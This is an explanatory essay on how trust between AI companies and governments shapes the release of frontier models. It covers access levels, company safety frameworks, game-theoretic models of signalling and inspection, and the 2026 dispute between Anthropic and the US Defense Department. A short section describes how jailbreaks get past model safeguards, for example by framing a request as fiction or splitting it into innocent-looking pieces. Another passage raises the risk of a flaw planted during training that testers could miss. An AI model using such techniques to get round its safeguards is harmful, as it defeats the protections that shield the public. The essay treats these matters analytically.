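# Trust between AI companies and governments, and how it limits the release of powerful AI

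## How is a powerful AI model released, and who decided before 2026?

A company with a new AI model can keep it for its own staff, lend it to a few outsiders, sell access to anyone who pays, or publish it for download. Governments care about the choice because a model that helps engineers find flaws in software can also help criminals find them. Officials usually know less about the model than the people who built it. They can take the company's word for what the model does and how well its protections work, test some of those claims themselves, or try to stop or narrow the release. Until 2026 the companies made these decisions almost alone. That year the US government began to influence when the most capable American models came out and who could use them, so how much officials and companies trusted each other began to affect ordinary users.

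### Trust, and whether a company deserves it

A government trusts an AI company when it is willing to rely on the company's claims and conduct where it cannot fully check them. Companies trust or distrust governments in the same sense. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, similarly describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

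The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted. A driver who cannot inspect her own brakes trusts her mechanic if she is willing to drive because he says they are sound. The mechanic is trustworthy if he knows his job and told her the truth. She can trust a careless mechanic or distrust a good one, and a government can make either mistake about an AI company.

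A car owner who pays a second garage to inspect her brakes needs less trust in the first. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues argue that an employee can cooperate with a coworker they don't trust if some outside control would punish deceit. Much of the argument about AI releases is about how far such checks can replace the trust that releases now depend on.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone means relying on both their competence and their willingness, usually for a particular task, so a government can doubt one but not the other. It might believe that a company reports its test results honestly but doubt that its engineers can keep a filter from failing, or admire the engineers but suspect that commercial pressure shapes what they report. The encyclopedia also discusses the political theorist Russell Hardin's view that people are trustworthy when they want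 to keep a relationship going and so treat the other party's interests as part of their own. This view fits companies and governments fairly well, since a company has reasons to stay on good terms with its regulators and government customers. The standard objection to Hardin, that one party can keep the relationship going while neglecting whatever the other cannot see, also applies to them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose means that the model can do many kinds of task, as in the definition of frontier AI adopted by *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Some writers prefer to define the frontier by the amount of computing used in training, because a government can measure that before anyone knows what the model can do. Transformative AI is a stronger term, for AI powerful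 enough to change the economy, security or research on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a frontier model may fall far short of that.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. None of them is specifically for a government. A slightly different scale, with five levels, is more useful for the events of 2026.

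The lowest level of release is internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Companies often place few restrictions on models at this stage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe staff working with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. The company can log all of this and switch the model off at any time, provided someone is monitoring it. A public product generates complaints, press reports and independent studies, but officials and other outsiders learn about internal use only what the company chooses to tell them. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop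 them. If so, every release of such a system will follow a period when only the company knows what the model can do.

The next stage is government access, usually for testing and sometimes for an agency's own work. Where the model runs determines how much of this use the company can see. If officials send their questions to the company's servers, the company can record the traffic and close the account. This may trouble an agency whose questions are secret. If the company hands over the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes the model work), it must then rely on its contract and the agency's security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that independent safety tests would need controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights.

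Trusted partners are organisations chosen to use a model before its general release, often after checks on their identity and purpose. Giving a model only to these users is called a restricted release. Solaiman observes that selecting users makes controls easier to enforce, and that a company can revoke access as long as the model stays on the company's own machines. But partners can still share passwords or screens, and a partner who holds the weights can pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

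General release makes the model available to the public, normally through the company's own chat application or an interface that lets other firms' software send requests. The company can still track accounts, cap requests, ban users, repair a filter overnight or withdraw the whole model. But it cannot take back answers that people already have, and Solaiman warns that attackers can exploit a system just by sending it questions. According to the research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the main advantage of this kind of controlled interface is that the developer can monitor use and revoke access. The review also notes that the developer makes all these decisions about its own interface.

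The most open releases let people download the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, though the largest models need more hardware than some people have. Users can remove the content filters, and the developer can neither see what they do nor recall their copies. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, which help others study the system or build a similar one.

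A company can widen access to a model in stages and later restrict it again, unless it has published the weights, which it cannot recall. So a cautious company or government prefers to start with limited access, even when it expects the model to prove harmless.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and testing

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to try to stop people from using a model to cause harm. The company usually trains the model to refuse certain requests, checks questions and answers with other software to catch what the refusals miss, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to give what its safeguards should refuse. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel, or split it into pieces that each look innocent. Some jailbreaks are narrow and work for only a few tasks, while universal jailbreaks work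 for most. A company can often patch a narrow jailbreak and argue that it could have done little harm. That argument is harder to make about a universal jailbreak, because it removes most of the protection used to justify releasing the model.

In pre-deployment testing, a government or other outside body examines a model before release. Testers want to know the most a skilled person could get the model to do, and whether a determined attacker could get past its safeguards. To measure the model's full capabilities, they may need a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the company can supply. One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, but two weeks of failed attempts don't prove that there are none. Testing before release also can't find every problem because, as Solaiman points out, some effects of a system appear only once people use it.

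Four public bodies recur in the events of 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence for the United States and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks, so it employs people who can judge a model's skill at hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls, which can require a company to get a government licence before its technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

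### Who decided, from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI made the best-known early decision to hold back a language model, and made it by itself. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), the company announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a version about 8% of that size instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

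In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance on withholding the full model and would now publish larger and larger versions in turn. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explained that the purpose was to allow time between releases to weigh risks and benefits. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

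Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the models at OpenAI's invitation. In August OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell University, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which it judged too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and Cornell's readers found the largest model only marginally more credible than the one before it (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). OpenAI gave that small difference as a reason for releasing the largest model.

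It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. Misuse may have failed to appear because the staged release worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other groups also soon had similar technology. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times its size. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic text during these months, and its first announcement had urged governments to monitor the effects of such systems more systematically. But OpenAI itself set the timetable, chose the partners and judged the evidence. Solaiman later found that, over the following years, large companies had become increasingly inclined to keep powerful models closed, and that whoever built a system still largely decided how to release it.

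The US government's first general attempt to influence release decisions was a set of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, and each decided for itself how much testing was enough.

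Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, replaced some of the promises with duties. Its main trigger was the amount of computing used in training, set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That was five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Regulators would have preferred to use a model's dangerous abilities as the trigger, but people often discover those only after training, or even after release. Belfield sorts the requirements of this period into four groups. Companies had to notify the government of very large training runs, describe how they protected the models from theft, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share the results of their safety tests.

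These rules required companies only to inform the government. A company that had submitted its test results did not have to wait for an answer, and in September 2024 Belfield listed official authorisation of releases as a possible later step. The change was still considerable because, by his account, governments had previously learned of a new model when the company announced it publicly or chose to tell them in advance. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the federal government lost its general right to be informed.

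The arrangement that survived depended on the companies' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the public could use them. Such tests let government scientists put their own questions to an unreleased frontier model, which is much better than reading a company's summary. But the companies still supplied the model, the time and the background information, and neither institute could forbid a release. The 2026 agreements and executive order built on this arrangement.

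By the end of 2025, some legislatures had made disclosure a legal requirement. California passed SB 53 in September and New York's RAISE Act followed in December, while the European Union's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August. Kwon and Casper examined how these laws treat models in internal use and found that they rely heavily on what the companies themselves report. Under both state laws, developers send officials confidential risk summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and neither law provides for independent verification. In the EU, the developer judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

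### The companies' own frameworks

Because there was so little outside control, the most important rules for a release were the ones a company wrote for itself. Companies published these rules as safety frameworks, in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and describes how it will test for them and what protections it will apply when a model crosses a threshold. Four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Another 13 had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one by February 2025. Several never did, including the French company Mistral AI.

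*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) is the fullest examination of these documents. It scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

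Those numbers look worse than they are, because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and the other industries had decades to develop their habits. It is fairer to compare the companies with one another. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each point would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies had left out commitments that at least one competitor had put in writing. This comparison is imperfect too, because a company far from the frontier can make an ambitious promise that it may never have to keep.

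The frameworks' most specific statements about release decisions concern procedure. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for describing how the company decides whether a model goes ahead. Company insiders make these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership may act without it, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not establish who had the final say or a veto in many of the other frameworks.

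No company's safety policy set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. A government that read one of these policies before a release could not predict with any confidence what the company would do.

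Companies differed in what they promised to tell governments. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than its second level of protection, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised its own government detailed reports. OpenAI's framework mentioned working with governments but did not specify what the company would share. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion. An outside test reassures a government much less if the company can edit the report.

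Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. They cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as one that behaved worse. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the customary report describing the model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version, published in August, left them out. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

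The ranking itself has weaknesses. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The most serious weakness, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company with strong practices and a thin document may score lower than one with weaker practices and a clearer document. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

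## Why does a lack of trust lead to narrower public access?

A government that cannot tell a careful AI company from a careless one still has to respond when either wants to release a model. Its best response depends on how likely the company's safety claim is to be true and how bad things would be if it were false. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how these two factors combine, and nobody has measured either factor for a real release.

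Suppose a company claims that its safeguards will keep people from doing serious harm with a new model. Let *q* be the government's probability that the claim is true, *B* the benefit of release if it is true, and *L* the loss if it is false. The expected value of release is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*. If blocking the model is worth zero, release is acceptable only if this value is positive, which requires

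*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 10, the government needs *q* to be above 0.5 to accept a release. If the company's next model is much better at hacking, so that *L* rises to 90 while *B* stays at 10, the government needs *q* to be above 0.9. If *q* is 0.8 for both models, the government would accept the first release but not the second, even though the company is no less honest or competent. The trust gap is the difference between the confidence a government needs to accept a release and the confidence it has. For the new model, the gap is 0.1.

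The required *q* depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so it would still be 0.5 if the new model's benefits had also grown ninefold. This explanation of narrowing access therefore assumes that the possible harm grows faster than the benefit as models improve. That is plausible for hacking, since a few criminals with a good tool can attack thousands of organisations, but less plausible for a model that is mainly better at translating documents.

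### Why restricted release is attractive

The government can also accept a restricted release. Suppose giving the new model only to trusted partners would bring a benefit of 4 if the claim is true and a loss of 9 if it is false. The required *q* then falls to 9/13, or about 0.69.

| Option | Benefit if claim is true | Loss if claim is false | Required *q* | Expected value at *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
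| General release, earlier model | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 |
| General release, new model | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | −10 |
| Restricted release, new model | 4 | 9 | 0.69 | 1.4 |

At *q* = 0.8, restricted release of the new model is better than either blocking it or releasing it to everyone, because choosing the users removes 90% of the possible loss but only 60% of the benefit. If partners were so careless with their passwords that the loss fell only to 36, the required *q* would be 0.9 again and the restriction would achieve nothing.

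The option of restricted release also makes general release harder to justify. At *q* = 0.92, general release is worth 2, so a government that could only allow or block it would allow it, but restricted release is worth almost 3. General release becomes the best option only when *q* is above about 0.93. A government with a list of trusted partners will therefore sometimes delay public access to a model it would otherwise have allowed. Access can also change quickly in either direction. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was on general release for only three days in June 2026 before its withdrawal.

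### What a test adds

Suppose the government gives the new model a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 companies with *q* = 0.8, 800 have safe models, of which 760 pass, and 200 have unsafe ones, of which 40 pass. Of the 800 models that pass, 760 are safe, so a pass raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.95, which is enough for general release.

If unsafe models pass 60% of the time, 120 of them get through, and a pass raises *q* only to about 0.86. This is still below the 0.9 needed, and a company that has done everything asked of it may reasonably feel cheated. The test has to catch at least 58% of unsafe models for a pass to raise this company's *q* above 0.9.

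The effect of a pass also depends on how much the government trusted the company beforehand. If the government's initial *q* was 0.5, a pass on the better test raises it only to about 0.83, so a less trusted company needs a stricter test, or several tests, to get the same release. Some safe models also fail the better test, and in the example they make up 40 of the 200 failures.

### Why the company's word is not enough

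The company usually knows more about its model than any test will show, but the government may not be able to learn what it knows by asking. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a problem of private information, in which the regulator cannot observe what kind of company it faces and a company may misreport its kind to get a better outcome. If a company wants general release whether or not its safeguards work, it will claim that they work in both cases. The government then learns nothing from the claim, and *q* stays at 0.8.

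Economists call claims like this cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the more common case where the speaker and listener share some interests. It finds that the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

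Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the government wants restrictions exactly as strict as the risk. The company knows the risk but wants restrictions 0.1 milder. If the government believed exact figures, the company would understate each one by 0.1, and if the government corrected for that, the company would understate them by more. But the government can believe a report that the risk is "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". It then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the risk is 0.6, the company would like restrictions of 0.5, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it truthfully reports "below 0.7". If the company wanted restrictions 0.25 milder, the government couldn't believe any report.

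Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticise economists both for assuming that talk leads to good outcomes and for assuming that nobody should ever believe it. AI companies have some reasons to be honest, because they could lose customers, face lawsuits or be believed less about their next model. A 2018 entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, also titled *Cheap Talk*, lists three ways to learn more from a biased expert: talk for longer, ask other experts, or write a contract that changes the expert's incentives. Asking other experts is part of the case for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which warns against companies "grading their own homework".

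Talk is more useful when the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of verifiable disclosure with cheap talk. If every company could prove its model's safety score, the company with the best score would publish it. The next best would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and soon only the worst would stay silent. But AI companies can only partly prove their scores. A company can prove that it ran a test and got a certain result, but it is much harder to prove that it didn't run ten other tests and leave out the bad ones.

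### Signals that cost something

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn about applicants whose descriptions of themselves are worthless as evidence. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would be left with 0.5 after paying for 1.5 units, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive applicant would be left with 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can then tell them apart by their education, even though it teaches nobody anything in this example.

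This works only because better applicants find education easier. A long safety report is a poor signal because a careless company can hire people to write one too. Agreeing to a hard test with a penalty for failure is a better signal. Suppose a company can choose between immediate restricted release, worth 4 to it, and a test that leads to general release, worth 10, if it passes and a loss of 4 if it fails. With the better test described above, a company that knows its model is safe expects to gain 9.3 from taking the test. A company that knows its model is unsafe expects to lose 1.2, so it chooses restricted release. But if unsafe models pass 60% of the time, the second company expects to gain 4.4, which is more than restricted release is worth, so it takes the test too. A weak test therefore makes both the result and the company's choice less informative.

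Signals can be wasteful. In Spence's example, any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education separates the applicants, and higher requirements in that range only add to the burden on the productive ones. Similarly, a government could keep adding safety requirements after it had learned which companies were careful. Spence left out reputation because he was writing about people who look for jobs too rarely to build one. The leading AI companies, however, deal with the same officials repeatedly, so a record of accurate reports can partly replace burdensome signals.

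*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts the political scientist James Fearon's models of costly signalling to states competing over powerful AI, where one state wants to convince a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage against that rival. Two of the signals it considers are accepting a loss now and "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer a loss if you later break a promise. An AI company could tie its hands by signing a contract to pay a large sum if its safety claim proved false.

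### Inspections

If a company's signals don't convince the government, the government can inspect the company. The mathematics of inspection comes from Cold War arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a condition for when inspection deters a state from breaking a treaty. If there are no false alarms, the state complies when the probability of detection is greater than *gain* / (*gain* + *sanction*), where the gain is what it gets from undetected cheating and the sanction is what it suffers if caught. This has the same form as the condition for release. If the gain is 30 and the sanction is 10, inspectors must catch more than 75% of violations. If the sanction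 rises to 90, the threshold falls to 25%.

Large fines may not replace good inspections, because inspectors respond to incentives too. Avenhaus also analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium the operator checks just often enough that the expected fine equals the fare, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, it checks one passenger in 20. If the fine doubles, the operator checks half as often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a similar "paradox of penalties", where the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's payoffs, so harsher penalties lead to fewer audits and no better behaviour. In laboratory experiments it reviews, people inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. Fines probably help, but a government that relies on them may let its testing staff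 shrink.

The timing of inspections also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game and includes the case of an inspector with one inspection to use over two periods. If the other side would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of one third. Once he has used the inspection, the other side can cheat freely. An inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule does better, because the other side then obeys as long as any inspections remain. A government that tests a model once, on a date the company knows, gives up the advantage of being unpredictable. The company could change the model or loosen its safeguards the following week.

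Repeated audits catch more problems than a single audit, but they take time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a problem in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given problem is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three years, but a developer may replace an AI model within months.

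### Will the regulator do its job?

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines whether regulators will inspect at all. In its model, users choose whether to adopt AI, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. Everyone tends to copy whoever is doing better. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them no benefit, so they stop enforcing, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them on balance and avoid it otherwise.

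Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. The first, paying regulators for catching unsafe developers, helps somewhat but can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers behave, regulators relax because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe developers return. The second remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the record is good. Regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI, so this gives them a reason to enforce. In the simulations, that funding is worth 4. When enforcement costs 0.5, safe development and adoption become stable. When it costs 5, enforcement costs more than the funding it brings in, and adoption falls even for AI that would have benefited its users despite being unsafe.

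They describe this last result as regulators restricting access because checking is too expensive. In the equations, users stay away rather than regulators restricting access, so this interpretation goes slightly beyond the mathematics. But the result fits the decision model above, in which some useful AI goes unused when good checks are too expensive. The simulations cannot show how large the effect is for a real government, because their payoffs are invented and "trust" in them means that people adopt the AI.

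More trust isn't always better. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models repeated dealings between users and an AI developer that adapts to them. It concludes that users should never trust developers completely, because developers exploit users who do. A government that accepted every claim from a friendly company would risk being exploited in the same way.

### What a company will disclose

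Some information can come only from the company, such as a jailbreak that its staff have just found. A company that cares only about its own losses will disclose the flaw only if it expects to lose more by hiding it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that officials would find out anyway, and that a company caught hiding the flaw would lose 100. The expected loss from hiding it is 30. The company will disclose the flaw if the result is a quick repair and some bad publicity, for a loss of 10, but not if the government would force the model off the market, for a loss of 40.

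Honest companies suffer from this too. Suppose that, among the 1,000 companies with *q* = 0.8, three quarters of those with unsafe models find the problem and report it. The silent companies are then 800 with safe models and 50 with unsafe ones, so *q* for a silent company rises to 0.94, just enough for general release. If the government punishes disclosure so harshly that nobody reports anything, it can't learn anything from a company's silence, and *q* falls back to 0.8. The public then loses access to the safe models too.

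*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) found two advantages in letting people report their own violations. The authorities don't have to spend money detecting those violations, and the people who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. However, a company that can confess without penalty has less reason to prevent flaws. The government can limit this problem by setting the penalty after disclosure just below the expected penalty for concealment (29 in the example).

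This is hard to do for dangerous AI models. When a company discloses a serious flaw, the government's *q* for that model rightly falls, and restricting the model may be the best decision. But each such decision leads companies to expect heavy losses from disclosure. The government could promise to restrict the model without otherwise punishing the company, but the company would still lose revenue and would have to trust the promise. If it suspects that officials will use the flaw against it in an unrelated dispute, it will expect greater losses and disclose less, which gives officials more reason to distrust it.

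### Where the decision model goes wrong

*q* combines two judgments, because a government can doubt a company's honesty and its competence separately. If it gives each a probability of 0.9 and the two are independent, the probability that the company has both is 0.81, which is too low for general release of the new model. Agencies may also disagree, since one that employs hackers and one that promotes exports see different evidence, and a single *q* doesn't specify whose estimate counts.

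The common argument that competitors will release something similar anyway works only if a rival's model would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose a rival's model will soon be available to criminals, so that blocking this one prevents only 18 of the 90 units of loss. If blocking it still deprives the public of all 10 units of benefit, the required *q* drops from 0.9 to about 0.64. But if the rival's model also provides most of the benefit, so that blocking this one deprives the public of only 2 units, the required *q* is 0.9 again. The first case could arise if criminals were happy to use a foreign model that hospitals and banks would avoid. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their own model also leaves out most of the race between companies, as well as the possibility that developers will move to places with lighter rules.

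Blocking a model can also do harm. While defenders wait, criminals with other tools keep finding software flaws that the model could have helped to fix. If waiting causes an additional loss of 10, general release needs a *q* of only 0.8 to be as good as blocking, which is exactly the company's *q* in the example. But if restricted release avoids that loss by giving the model to the defenders who need it most, it is still worth 1.4, far better than either alternative. The harm from delay is therefore a stronger argument against blocking a model than against restricting it.

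Finally, officials have their own aims. The public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a benefit they prevented, so their personal *L* may be much larger than society's. They may also want to reward a company that supports the government or punish one that criticises it. An outsider who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether it came from doubts about the safeguards, fear of blame or a political grudge. Seeing how officials respond to better evidence from the company can help, because those who doubt the safeguards should become more willing to accept the release, while those with a grudge have no reason to change their minds.

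## What had damaged trust between Washington and Anthropic by June 2026?

When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026, it had been fighting publicly with the US government for more than three months. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, the Defense Department had designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic had sued. Meanwhile, other officials were arranging to use the company's newest model.

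### A contract with two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts alongside it.

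Department staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and officials demanded that Anthropic replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

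Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law might not rule them out. He defended the restriction on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

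If neither side wanted these uses, the dispute was mainly about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* sides with the government, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm, because its software might not carry out a commander's order in battle.

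Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, as long as the department has time to switch, and the department gave itself six months to do so when the break came.

Each side was asking the other for trust. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms there, so accepting "all lawful uses" meant trusting officials to judge what was lawful. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, asked Anthropic to do that in one email.

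Michael was unwilling to rely on Anthropic's flexibility in return. He recalled that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering to make exceptions, but Michael concluded that it wanted the power to approve operations.

### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same product as either too dangerous to use or too important to lose.

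Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that included business unrelated to the military. Formal notices under two procurement laws followed on 4 March. No US company had received this designation before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

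OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI as Anthropic was losing the Pentagon's business. In a memo to his staff that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He ran a rival company that had just lost that business, so the memo is better evidence of his distrust than of what OpenAI had agreed to.

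On 5 June the administration turned its position in the dispute into a general rule. According to Chatham House, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Other suppliers now knew that keeping a restriction like Anthropic's would probably lose them their government contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

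Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had issued its two designations under different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended one of the designations on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The department explained its decision only in a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first.

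The government dropped the claim without contradicting this evidence, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and argued its case in public. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

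After learning how the system worked, officials changed their explanation for the designation but kept it in place, which suggests that their doubts were not purely technical. Their remaining worry still had some basis, because testers could easily miss a flaw planted during training.

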